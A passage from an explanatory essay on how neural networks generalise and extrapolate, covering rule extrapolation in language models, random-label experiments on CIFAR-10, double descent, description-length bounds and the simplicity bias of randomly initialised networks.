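Changing the inputs can have the same effect as changing the architecture. Xu and colleagues also trained graph networks to predict how three bodies move under gravity. Given masses, positions and velocities, the networks failed when the masses doubled or the bodies came closer together than in training. The researchers then added an input for each pair of bodies: the mass of one times the vector to it from the other, divided by the cube of the distance between them. The networks could in principle have computed this from the original inputs. With it supplied, they only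 needed to learn linear steps, and their errors outside the training range dropped.

The triangle wave is even simpler to fix. If we give the network x modulo 2 instead of x, the input 5 becomes 1, and f(1) = 1 is correct. Every later input also falls between 0 and 2, where the network already fits the wave, so it only has to interpolate.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, test this with a sine curve and a polynomial that nearly coincides with it,

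x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial differ by at most 0.007. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. The researchers trained a network with five hidden layers on the sine from −π to π and tested it from π to 3π. They divided the average error by the average size of the true values, so a network that always predicts zero would have an error of 100 per cent. When given x as its input, the network had an error of 0.3 per cent inside the training range and 155.9 per cent outside it. An identical network given sin x and cos x as inputs had an error of 0.3 per cent both inside and outside the range.

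When the polynomial supplied the training data, the plain network's error was 154.3 per cent measured against the sine and 100.5 per cent against the polynomial. It had continued both curves wrongly, and in almost the same way. The network with the sine and cosine inputs would be just as wrong if the polynomial were the truth, with an error of 99.8 per cent. For that case the researchers used a method that looks for a formula with few terms. Given x itself as an input, it recovered the polynomial exactly but failed completely on the sine. Choosing the inputs therefore assumes something about the source in advance, much as fixing the carbon dioxide cycle at one year does.

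Perfect measurements could tell the two curves apart inside the training range, but a little noise makes this impossible in practice. Aguilar and colleagues prove a bound on how well any test can choose between two such functions. With 1,000 examples spread evenly over the range and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, no test can guarantee being right more than 59 per cent of the time whichever curve is the true one. Reaching 97.5 per cent would take about 73,000 examples. A single measurement at x = 4.5, a little outside the range, is enough for 95 per cent, because the curves are 0.34 apart there. The same limit applies to choosing between models by cross-validation on data from inside the range.

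Suitable inputs don't always enable a neural network to extrapolate. The functions x² and 4^(x−1) are equal at x = 1 and x = 2, but at x = 10 the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues fitted noisy data from x² between 1 and 2, after taking logarithms of both input and output, which turns the curve into a straight line. Between 2 and 10, ordinary linear regression had an error of 3.2 per cent, while a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3 per cent. The network still had to extrapolate because the logarithm of 10 lies outside the range of the training logarithms, whereas sine and cosine map every future input back to values that occurred in training.

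### Other units and exact rules

A designer can also change the units. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when their units resemble the target function. Networks with units that square their input learned a quadratic function correctly with two layers but not with four, because repeated squaring produces powers far above the second. Networks with units based on tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off on both sides, extrapolated tanh itself if the training range was wide enough, but not other functions.

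Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that far enough from the data, the output of a network of such S-shaped units approaches a constant exponentially fast. They contrast this with physical laws such as the equations of fluid flow, which cover both smooth and turbulent flow, while a network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulent flow badly. They suggest another way to prefer short descriptions, which is to rank functions by the number of bits needed to write down a differential equation that the function satisfies. A sine ranks as simple because it obeys y″ = −y.

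The proposed network adds together subnetworks of different depths. On a sine, it cut the mean squared error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082. The first figure is worse than predicting zero everywhere, which gives an error of at most 1 for a sine of height 1. On tanh, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076. On a record of electricity data, the gain ranged from 23 per cent on the shortest test window to about 1 per cent on the longest. The new network still consists of S-shaped units, so by the paper's theorem its output must level off too, and its success on the sine can't last for many periods.

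Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Exactness at Inference*, that a model generalises outside its training data only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that produced the data. On this view, ReLU networks succeed on linear targets because they can represent linear rules exactly. Xu and colleagues' theorem concerns the solution that gradient descent reaches, whereas this argument concerns what the architecture can express at all. It therefore implies that no change to the training procedure would help a network that cannot express the required structure.

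They also measured the effect of more data by training a network with 12 ReLU units on x², using 5, 10, 25 and then 150 evenly spaced points. Its error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends it used rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from placing the bends better inside the range, and the network still followed straight lines outside it. Smooth units can behave less predictably. A GELU unit, a rounded version of the ReLU, is nearly straight far out on one side and nearly zero on the other. In the researchers' measurement, a network of GELU units diverged on both sides instead of leveling off on one. This is probably because a network usually contains units facing each way.

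Their criterion is useful for predicting how a design will fail, but "only if" is too strong unless we demand exact answers. Assuming a constant growth rate for twenty years gave a carbon dioxide level within 5 ppm of the actual level in 2023, although the true process is not linear. We also can't apply the criterion without knowing the process, which the data don't determine. Rocha and colleagues accept a version of this point, since they say that in every known repair a person supplied the right structure in advance.

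Whether a model has recovered the exact rule also affects how well it estimates its own uncertainty. In one of their tests, the target was a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. A model that had recovered the exact rule could identify the 56.3 per cent of distant questions whose answers are determined by the training data. Collections of neural networks were confidently wrong on those questions. The one-point example showed a mild form of this problem, since the networks' spread was narrower than their own kernel implied it should be.

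### Rules that a prompt has already broken

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) studies extrapolation for sequences of symbols, rather than the numerical ranges discussed so far. It uses formal languages, which are sets of sequences defined by exact rules. In one of them, every sequence consists of some a's followed by the same number of b's. This combines two rules: the a's come first, and the two counts are equal. A network learns from correct sequences to predict the next symbol, and the researchers then give it an opening such as bbaab. No continuation can fix the order, but one more a would make the counts equal. The researchers call it rule extrapolation when the network's continuation still satisfies the remaining rule.

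They compared several designs. An LSTM reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. The xLSTM extends it with a larger memory. Mamba also carries a running summary and selects what to keep. A transformer compares each symbol directly with the earlier ones. The table gives the share of completions that obeyed the remaining rule, averaged over five training runs. Chance is the score of a model that picks every symbol at random.

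| Language | Remaining rule | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| a's, then as many b's | Equal counts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| a's, b's, c's in equal numbers | Equal counts | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
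| Two kinds of brackets, nested | Square brackets match | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Two kinds of brackets, paired only | Square brackets pair up | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

The third row is the cleanest comparison because all four designs followed both rules perfectly on ordinary openings. The transformer had a slightly higher test loss than the others, 0.022 against 0.019, yet it equalised the counts in 66 per cent of the impossible cases, compared with 30 per cent for Mamba. Since the data were the same, the difference must come from the designs and how they train.

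In the first two rows, the transformer also failed on ordinary openings, getting the even number right in only 39 and 16 per cent of cases, so its low scores are not specifically failures of extrapolation. Both languages require keeping track of whether a count is odd or even, which transformers are known to do poorly. Results also varied widely between runs, and the researchers recorded the best rule-following score from each run, which inflates the scores of every design.

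Mészáros and colleagues then ask what an ideal learner should do with bbaab. The training source never produces this opening, so the probability of the next symbol given the opening is undefined (zero divided by zero). Two models can agree on every sequence the source can produce and still disagree about everything after bbaab. The researchers propose a mixture of hypotheses that favors short programs, as Solomonoff's does, but in which each hypothesis makes predictions for every possible opening, including the forbidden ones. Unlike in Solomonoff's setting, the weights on the hypotheses always affect some predictions, because even unlimited training data contain no forbidden openings.

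The researchers tracked a transformer as it trained on the a's and b's, and they present the result as evidence that transformers have a similar preference for simplicity. The transformer first learned to put the a's before the b's and only later to equalise the counts, and they consider the order rule simpler. This fits their proposal, but a network can check the order by looking at neighbouring symbols, while the counts depend on the whole sequence. Gradient descent may find local rules first, which would support the account based on the training algorithm equally well.

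### Approximating a curve or a learner

These results help settle the LessWrong argument about approximation theorems. Cybenko, Hornik and others proved in 1989 that neural networks are universal approximators, meaning that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to within any positive tolerance. The theorem doesn't constrain the network outside that region. The function f matches the triangle wave exactly from 0 to 2 but is off by 4 at x = 5. More units could extend the match to a larger region, but no finite ReLU network can match the whole wave, because its output eventually becomes a straight line. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the good approximation. So lsusr was right about a plain network that takes x as its input and learns from one stretch of a curve.

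But the input to a network can also be a whole data set together with a question about it. In the one-point example, the linear kernel observes y at x and then predicts y × q/x at a new input q. This prediction is a continuous function of x, y and q on the bounded region where x lies between 1 and 2, y between −10 and 10, and q between 0 and 10, so some network approximates it everywhere in that region. Given x = 1, y = 2 and q = 4, the network outputs about 8. This extrapolates from the single observation, even though the three numbers lie within the region where the network approximates the rule.

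The same holds for any fixed number of noisy observations and any continuous kernel, because the posterior mean is then a continuous function of the observations and the question. With a periodic kernel, such a network would continue a wave past the data it was given. The commenter was therefore right that a neural network can in principle extrapolate by Bayesian inference. But the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and a network can learn them only if its training tasks reflect a suitable prior.

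The exception lsusr made for neural ordinary differential equations has a similar explanation. Suppose a network learns how the position and speed of a swinging weight change from moment to moment. After one full swing, both return to values that occurred in training, so the network can predict the tenth swing from the same kind of inputs it was trained on, although small errors can build up. In suitable units, the position and speed are the sine and cosine of time, the same two inputs Aguilar and colleagues supplied by hand.

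A network that approximates a learner still has a training range, which now consists of data sets and questions. If a ReLU network approximates inference with a periodic kernel for questions up to q = 10, its output at q = 1,000 again lies on a straight line.

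## Image classifiers that also fit random labels

Classifying photographs is easier than continuing a curve past its last point, because researchers usually test a classifier on photographs from the same source as its training set. CIFAR-10, for example, contains 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks. A network learns from 50,000 of them and then labels the other 10,000. A high score shows in-distribution generalisation, but not how the network would handle drawings or pictures taken in fog. The test is still useful for comparing explanations of generalisation based on limited capacity, the training algorithm or structure in the data, because an experimenter can change the labels, the network and the training method one at a time.

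### The classical account

A classifier's empirical error is the share of training examples it mislabels. Its true risk is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source. Training measures only the empirical error, so we need to know when the difference between the two, the generalisation gap, is small.

For a classifier chosen before seeing the data, the gap between empirical error and true risk is almost always small. If such a classifier mislabels 30 per cent of all pictures, its error on a random sample of 50,000 will nearly always be between 29 and 31 per cent. But a learning algorithm chooses its classifier after seeing the sample. Suppose there are only two labels and ten training pictures. Among 1,000 classifiers that label pictures by tossing coins, about one will get all ten right. An algorithm that searches for a perfect fit will pick that one, which has an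 empirical error of zero but a true risk of one half.

The classical solution is to bound the gap for every available classifier at once. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain that a class of classifiers has uniform convergence if, given enough examples, it is very likely that all its members have small gaps at the same time, whatever the source of the data. The guarantee then holds for whichever member the algorithm picks.

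A class of classifiers has uniform convergence if its capacity, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary labels, is limited. With two labels, the standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of labels. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, it is 3. A class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and a smaller dimension gives a stronger guarantee. The number of parameters is not a reliable measure of capacity. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can produce any combination of positive and negative values at any number of suitably chosen points.

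A small class need not have simple members, as the rival class of cubics showed in the puzzle of the three values. Ebtekar and colleagues add that reversing every classifier's answers on the same arbitrary set of inputs doesn't change the VC dimension of the class.

A learner underfits if its class of functions is too small to contain a good classifier, and overfits if the class is so large that it can fit the noise in the training data. The usual advice was to choose a class of intermediate size, or to combine a large class with regularisation, which accepts a worse fit to the training data to get a less complex function. On this view, test error first falls and then rises as the class gets larger.

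### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, and again after replacing every label with a random class. Random labels are unrelated to the pictures, so no classifier can expect more than 10 per cent accuracy on new ones. The networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, or 24 to 35 for each training picture. Two, Inception and AlexNet, were convolutional networks, and the others were multilayer perceptrons, which have no built-in assumption about neighbouring pixels. The researchers also trained a larger Inception network on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes.

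They switched several regularisers on and off, including data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the pictures, such as random crops, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. On ImageNet they also used dropout, which disables random units during training. For the perceptrons, the only regulariser was weight decay. All figures in the table are percentages, and the random-label results are for training without regularisers.

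| Network and data | Test accuracy, regularisers on | Test accuracy, regularisers off | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron with one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
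| Inception V3, ImageNet | 77.84 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The researchers didn't adjust the training settings for the random labels, and training took only a little longer. Inception even fitted random labels when random noise replaced the pictures. When only some labels were random, the networks learned from the correct ones and memorised the others, so they still fitted all the labels, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

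Zhang and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs for any n inputs of d numbers each. To build one, we assign each picture a different position on a line and give it its own unit, which bends the output just before that position. We then set the units' slopes in order along the line, choosing each slope so that the output for that unit's picture matches its label. Each unit outputs zero for all earlier pictures, so setting its slope doesn't change the labels already fitted. The researchers cropped the CIFAR-10 pictures to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 2,352, and 102,352 weights are enough to fit all 50,000 pictures. The networks in the experiment had more than ten times as many weights.

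### Why low capacity is not the explanation

The random-label results show that the classifiers training can reach don't form a low-capacity class, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain. A defender of the classical account could otherwise argue that the effective capacity is low because training reaches only a small part of what a network can represent. Uniform convergence has to hold for every source, including one with random labels. If the reachable classifiers formed a low-capacity class, the gap between their training error and true risk would be small on random labels too. The true risk there is about 90 per cent, so the training error would also have to be close to 90 per cent, but Inception's was zero. Any guarantee that covers all these classifiers must therefore allow a gap of about 90 percentage points, and it can't explain why the gap on the true labels was only 14 points without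 regularisers.

Regularisation doesn't explain the result either. Turning it off lowered Inception's test accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10 and 18 points on ImageNet, but the resulting 59.80 per cent on ImageNet was still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. Even with weight decay and dropout, Inception V3 fitted 91 per cent of the random labels. AlexNet failed to fit random labels with weight decay on, so low capacity remains a possible explanation in that case.

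Suppose the labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier has a true risk of 10 per cent. A classifier that fits every training label then has a gap of at least ten points between its training error and its true risk. No valid bound on this gap can shrink to zero as the training set grows, even if the classifier is nearly as good as possible.

The classical theorems still hold. Low capacity is necessary for a guarantee that covers every data source, but a network can do well on a particular source without such a guarantee. The argument also doesn't rule out bounds that depend on the data, such as those based on how clearly a classifier separates the classes.

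Capacity also doesn't explain why some networks did better than others on new pictures. Without regularisers, Inception and the three-layer perceptron both fitted all the true labels and all the random ones, but Inception classified 86 per cent of new pictures correctly and the perceptron 52 per cent. In Bayesian terms, if the labels contain no noise, this difference must come from the networks' priors, and the obvious reason their priors differ is Inception's convolutional design.

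### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 a pattern in test error known as double descent. As Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it, the error falls as models grow, rises until the model is just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again, even below its earlier minimum. The pattern appeared in neural networks and in methods based on decision trees. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces it with a linear model and traces the first reports to 1989 or earlier. A later analysis found that for several of the simpler methods the usual U-shape, a single fall and rise, returns if we measure capacity by the effective number of parameters, but it did not cover deep networks.

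A model with one training example shows how extra parameters can help. Suppose the example has the label 1 and a single feature with the value 0.1. The model multiplies the feature by a weight, so the weight must be 10, and any error in a new feature value becomes ten times larger in the prediction. If the example also has a second feature with the value 1, infinitely many pairs of weights fit, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.10 and 0.99. A model just large enough to fit its data must use whatever weights fit the noise. A larger model has many perfect fits, so its predictions depend on which one training produces.

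### The solution that gradient descent selects

Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, with features (2, 1) and label 5. Every pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fits the example. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the features, so starting from (0, 0) it can reach only multiples of (2, 1), and it stops at (2, 1). This pair has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of all the pairs that fit. It predicts 1 for a new input with features (0, 1), while the pairs (0, 5) and (2.5, 0), which also fit the training example, predict 5 and 0.

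Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent behaves this way in linear models that have at least as many weights as examples. They also computed the minimum-norm solution directly, without a regulariser, and tested it. Its test error was 1.2 per cent on the handwritten digits of MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the error was 46 per cent with a squared-exponential kernel applied to the pixels, and 17 per cent when a convolutional network with random, untrained filters first processed the pictures.

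A small norm alone doesn't predict success. When Zhang and colleagues processed the MNIST digits with a wavelet transform, the error halved to 0.6 per cent, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. The two-weight model shows why norms are hard to compare. If we record the second feature in units a tenth as large, the training example becomes (2, 10) and the new input (0, 10), and the minimum-norm solution predicts about 4.8 instead of 1. How well a preference for small weights works therefore depends on the features those weights multiply.

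A Bayesian learner makes the same prediction if it assumes no noise and its prior makes the two weights independent standard normal variables. Its kernel is the sum of the products of matching features, which is 5 for the training example with itself and 1 for the training example with the new input. The posterior mean is 5 × 1/5, or 1. If gradient descent starts from a draw from this prior instead of from zero, it ends at a draw from the posterior. For example, starting at (1, −2) leads to (3, −1). For linear models, then, gradient descent's tendency toward small weights can also be described as a particular prior.

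### A prior that allows almost anything

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) fitted a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel to CIFAR-10 with random labels. It reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pictures and 10.4 per cent on new ones, about the level of chance. So a learner that is Bayesian by construction can also memorise random labels. The Gaussian process's prior gives some weight to almost every function but much more to smooth ones. When the researchers altered only some of the labels, the process still fitted them all. As they altered more, its accuracy on new pictures declined gradually, as the networks' had, and the marginal likelihood fell.

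The random-label result is therefore weak evidence for a Bayesian account of neural networks rather than evidence against it. It is weak because many flexible learners could produce the same pattern. The squared-exponential kernel is a poor model of Inception's inductive bias, because its error on the true CIFAR-10 labels was more than three times Inception's.

Wilson describes the general recipe as a soft inductive bias, in which a learner keeps a very large class of functions but prefers some of them. His example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x. For weights wⱼ on the powers xʲ, the learner minimises

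−log likelihood + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1.

This corresponds to a prior in which each weight is normal with variance 1/(2γʲ). If γ is 2, the weight on x¹⁰ has about a thousandth of the prior variance of the constant term. Wilson shows that a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty of this kind fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise perfectly. On three kinds of curve, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, whatever the amount of data. A penalty can therefore prevent the wild variation seen in the polynomials that Griffiths fitted, without limiting their degree.

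### A bound based on description length

Zhang and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a "precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". Wilson answers that description length is such a measure. Before seeing the data, we fix a code that describes each classifier in some number of bits. We give a K-bit classifier the weight 2⁻ᴷ, as with programs in Solomonoff induction, and the weights add up to at most 1.

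For a single classifier chosen in advance, the probability that its error on m examples is more than ε below its true risk is at most e^(−2mε²). Suppose we accept a total probability δ that the bound fails for any classifier at all. We can divide δ among the classifiers according to their weights, so that each gets a share of δ × 2⁻ᴷ. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to this share and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all classifiers at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

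true risk ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

With K = 10,000 bits, m = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the added term is about 0.26, so a classifier of this length that fits every training picture has a true risk of at most 26 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for guessing. With K = 100,000, the term is 0.83, so the bound is nearly useless.

This bound differs for true and random labels. A random choice among ten classes carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, so 50,000 random labels carry about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces them all from the pictures cannot be compressed much below that length. The added term is then above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. A network that fits the true labels may be much more compressible. In practice, researchers train a network, compress it and measure the size of the file. Wilson cites a bound of this type for CIFAR-10, under which a network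 with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6 per cent, with at least 95 per cent probability. He also reports that larger networks can be more compressible after training than smaller ones. The bound then improves with size, as test error does in the second descent.

A tight bound doesn't show that the network has the prior 2⁻ᴷ, because the bound holds for any code fixed in advance, whichever functions the network tends to learn. It also doesn't explain why a short classifier fits photographs. Ebtekar and colleagues note that we can guarantee that a learner won't overfit or that it won't underfit, but not both. A class that includes every program will contain a function that fits, but the bound is useful only if that function has a short code.

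Like the bound for empirical risk minimisation, this one applies only to the source of the training examples. Suppose a short classifier tells camels from cows by looking for sand, and this works for 98 per cent of the training photographs. With the values above, its true risk on that source is at most 28 per cent. On camels in meadows and cows on beaches it would be wrong every time, although K, m and the training error haven't changed. If no picture is more than twice as likely under a new source as under the old one, the risk can at most double. This limit doesn't hold for pictures that the old source never produces, which are the ones that require extrapolation.

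### Structure in the photographs

Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that the classical theory overlooks the data because its guarantees must hold for every possible data source. Photographs have a particular structure. Within an object, brightness usually changes gradually from one pixel to the next, and it jumps at the object's edge. The same mixture of smooth areas and edges appears at many scales. In a set of woodland photographs from New Jersey, finer variations in brightness were weaker, with their strength falling as a power of spatial frequency. Photographs also contain correlations among groups of more than two pixels, and Batterman and Woodward present evidence that networks use these to tell classes apart. Few pictures are halfway between a cat and a dog, so most examples are far from the boundary between classes.

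Gradient descent probably favours functions with a low norm, but this doesn't explain why such functions generalise well. One explanation is that they suit images that are mostly smooth. The random-label experiment used the same networks and training settings, and generalisation disappeared when only the labels changed, so success depends on a match between the network and the data. This answers the objection that a network's preference for suitable functions is just a restriction on its function class and that the data therefore need no separate mention. The experiment can't show which features of photographs matter, because random labels remove every connection between picture and class.

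Data with a different structure provide a better test. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and colleagues, who argue that ReLU networks' preference for simplicity is nearly ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. This fits Norton's view that facts about a particular domain justify an induction.

### Which accounts compete

Low capacity competes with the other explanations for generalization, but it fails to explain why most of the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested generalize. The minimum-norm and prior accounts describe the same preference in linear models, and the structure of the data explains why that preference succeeds. Description length can be used to certify generalization, whatever its cause.

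Researchers still disagree about where a deep network's preference for functions that generalise comes from. It may already be present in the design, or gradient descent may have to find rare solutions that random weights would hardly ever produce. We can distinguish these possibilities by drawing weights at random until some fit the training data, and Wilson cites an experiment in which such networks performed competitively with trained ones. Researchers also disagree about how far the preference can be trusted. Wilson expects a bias towards short descriptions to help on most real-world problems, because real data tend to have short descriptions too. Batterman and Woodward attribute success to specific features of the data, so they expect current networks to do worse where those features are missing.

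## Counting the functions that random networks compute

A network with random weights computes some function, and some functions turn up far more often than others. We can measure how often each one appears by drawing the weights at random many times and recording which function the network computes each time. A function's share of the draws estimates its prior probability. If we then discard every draw that disagrees with the training data, each function's share of the remaining draws estimates its posterior probability.

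We can work this out exactly for one unit with two inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. The unit is on if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive, where w₁, w₂ and b are independent standard normal draws. Its outputs for the four input pairs define its function, so there are 16 functions.

| Function | How many | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always on, always off, or a copy or reversal of one input | 6 | 10.8% |
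| On for exactly one pair of inputs, or for exactly three | 8 | 4.4% |
| On only when the inputs differ, or only when they are equal | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the training data show that the unit is off for (−1, −1) and (−1, +1) and on for (+1, −1). Only two of the functions the unit can compute fit these data. One copies the first input, so it is on for (+1, +1), and the other is off there. Of the random units that fit the data, 71 per cent copy the first input. If all 16 functions had been equally likely, the two answers would have been too.

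### Seven inputs

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, ran this experiment on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so we can write each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such strings, and the researchers checked that the network can compute almost all of them.

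Their largest sample contained ten billion random networks. If all functions were equally likely, even a sample of this size would almost certainly not contain the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the function with rank r had a probability close to

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r)

This formula has no adjustable parameters. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1 per cent and the million most common functions a combined probability of about 16 per cent. Changing the distribution of the weights had little effect on the curve. The researchers also estimate that the probabilities of all the functions span 39 orders of magnitude. That estimate is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws are too few to measure a probability of one in 10³⁰.

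The common functions were simple. The researchers measured this with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the new pieces we meet when reading a string from left to right, so repetitive strings score low. Every function with a high probability had a low score. Probability also fell with other measures of complexity, such as the size of the shortest logical expression for the function. These results agree with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

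P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is an approximate complexity and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The bound applies when the rule that turns weights into functions is itself simple and many settings of the weights give the same function. It doesn't prove that random networks favour any functions, only that the favoured ones must be simple. A simple function can still be rare. "On when the inputs differ" takes five words to describe, but the single unit never computes it.

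When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on different target functions, its error on new inputs rose with the target's complexity. They also drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network, recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and again found that simpler labellings were more probable.

If this prior is what makes networks generalise, changing it should change how well they generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). According to the summary in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), the probability that an ordinary random network computes a given function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. Mingard and colleagues then moved the networks towards a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.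 The preference for simple functions weakened, and generalisation got worse. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the prior on purpose. But changing a network's starting weights can also affect how gradient descent trains it, so we also need to compare the results of training with the posterior directly.

### Gradient descent and the posterior

In practice, a network starts from a single random draw of its weights, which gradient descent then adjusts. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each adjustment from a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant step size approaches a solution and then keeps bouncing around it, and with suitable settings the points it visits approximate draws from a posterior. For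 a closer match, according to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the noise must be equally strong in every direction, stay the same during training, and have the right overall size. Real networks may not meet these conditions, so experiments are needed to find out whether SGD samples from the posterior.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, each from a different random start. They usually stopped training a network as soon as it classified all its training examples correctly. All the tasks had two classes, and the researchers treated two networks as computing the same function if their labels matched on every test example. They used the share of networks that ended at a function to estimate the probability that training finds it. They estimated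 the posterior with the Gaussian process for an infinitely wide untrained network.

The data included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere. The researchers trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs with SGD and four of its variants. The functions' posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities. Within that fraction, training tended to find the more probable functions more often. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the prior is the main source of the networks' inductive bias and that SGD is secondary.

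The match was not exact. On the handwritten digits, the variants of SGD found the same functions with slightly different frequencies. Changing the batch size also shifted the frequencies, though changing the step size could compensate. Adding max-pooling to the network, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, made the most accurate function more probable under the posterior and made training find it more often.

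The comparison covers only functions that training found, in fairly wide networks, and the posterior was an approximation. Wenzel and colleagues sampled the posteriors of finite networks and found larger differences between Bayesian and trained networks. We also know from the two kernels of infinitely wide networks that training all the weights does not give draws from the posterior, so we should not expect exact agreement. When probabilities differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, two estimates that differ by a factor of ten look close, but that difference can greatly affect accuracy.

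Gradient descent on the single unit favours the same function as the posterior, but more strongly. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a linear unit can separate two classes, long training on the logistic loss leads to the solution with the widest margin between them. For the three training examples above, this solution is w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and b = 0, or any positive multiple of it. Gradient descent therefore learns to copy the first input from every starting point, whereas only 71 per cent of the random units that fit the data do so.

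### Guessing until the data fit

A more direct test, called guess-and-check, uses no gradients. We draw all the weights at random, check whether the network fits the training data, and draw again if it doesn't. If the labels contain no noise, the first network that fits is an exact draw from the posterior. According to the volume hypothesis, guess-and-check works well because, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume.

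In the experiment that Wilson cites, Chiang and colleagues found that guess-and-check did about as well as gradient descent and improved as networks became wider, according to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025). Peleg and Hein disputed both findings in 2024. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had set the starting weights and scaled the loss. In Peleg and Hein's own experiments, gradient descent did better, and extra width helped only gradient descent.

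Peleg and Hein used only two classes and at most 32 training examples, because the number of guesses needed grows very fast with both. If a random network gave each of 30 pictures one of ten labels independently and at random, a perfect fit would take about 10³⁰ guesses on average. Pakman and colleagues avoided this problem with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. Their networks had about 76,000 or 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The algorithm moves from one network to another by flipping a few weights, while estimating how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It favours moves to combinations with low estimates, and each visit to a combination raises its estimate. Once the algorithm visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers. The longest run took 645 hours.

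The researchers then looked only at networks with no training errors and found their most common test accuracy. Sampling such networks at random would almost always give one with close to this accuracy. The table shows percentages averaged over three network designs. With ten classes, guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Data | Training pictures | Random networks that fit | Gradient descent | Difference |
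|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 29.6 | 57.8 | 28.2 |
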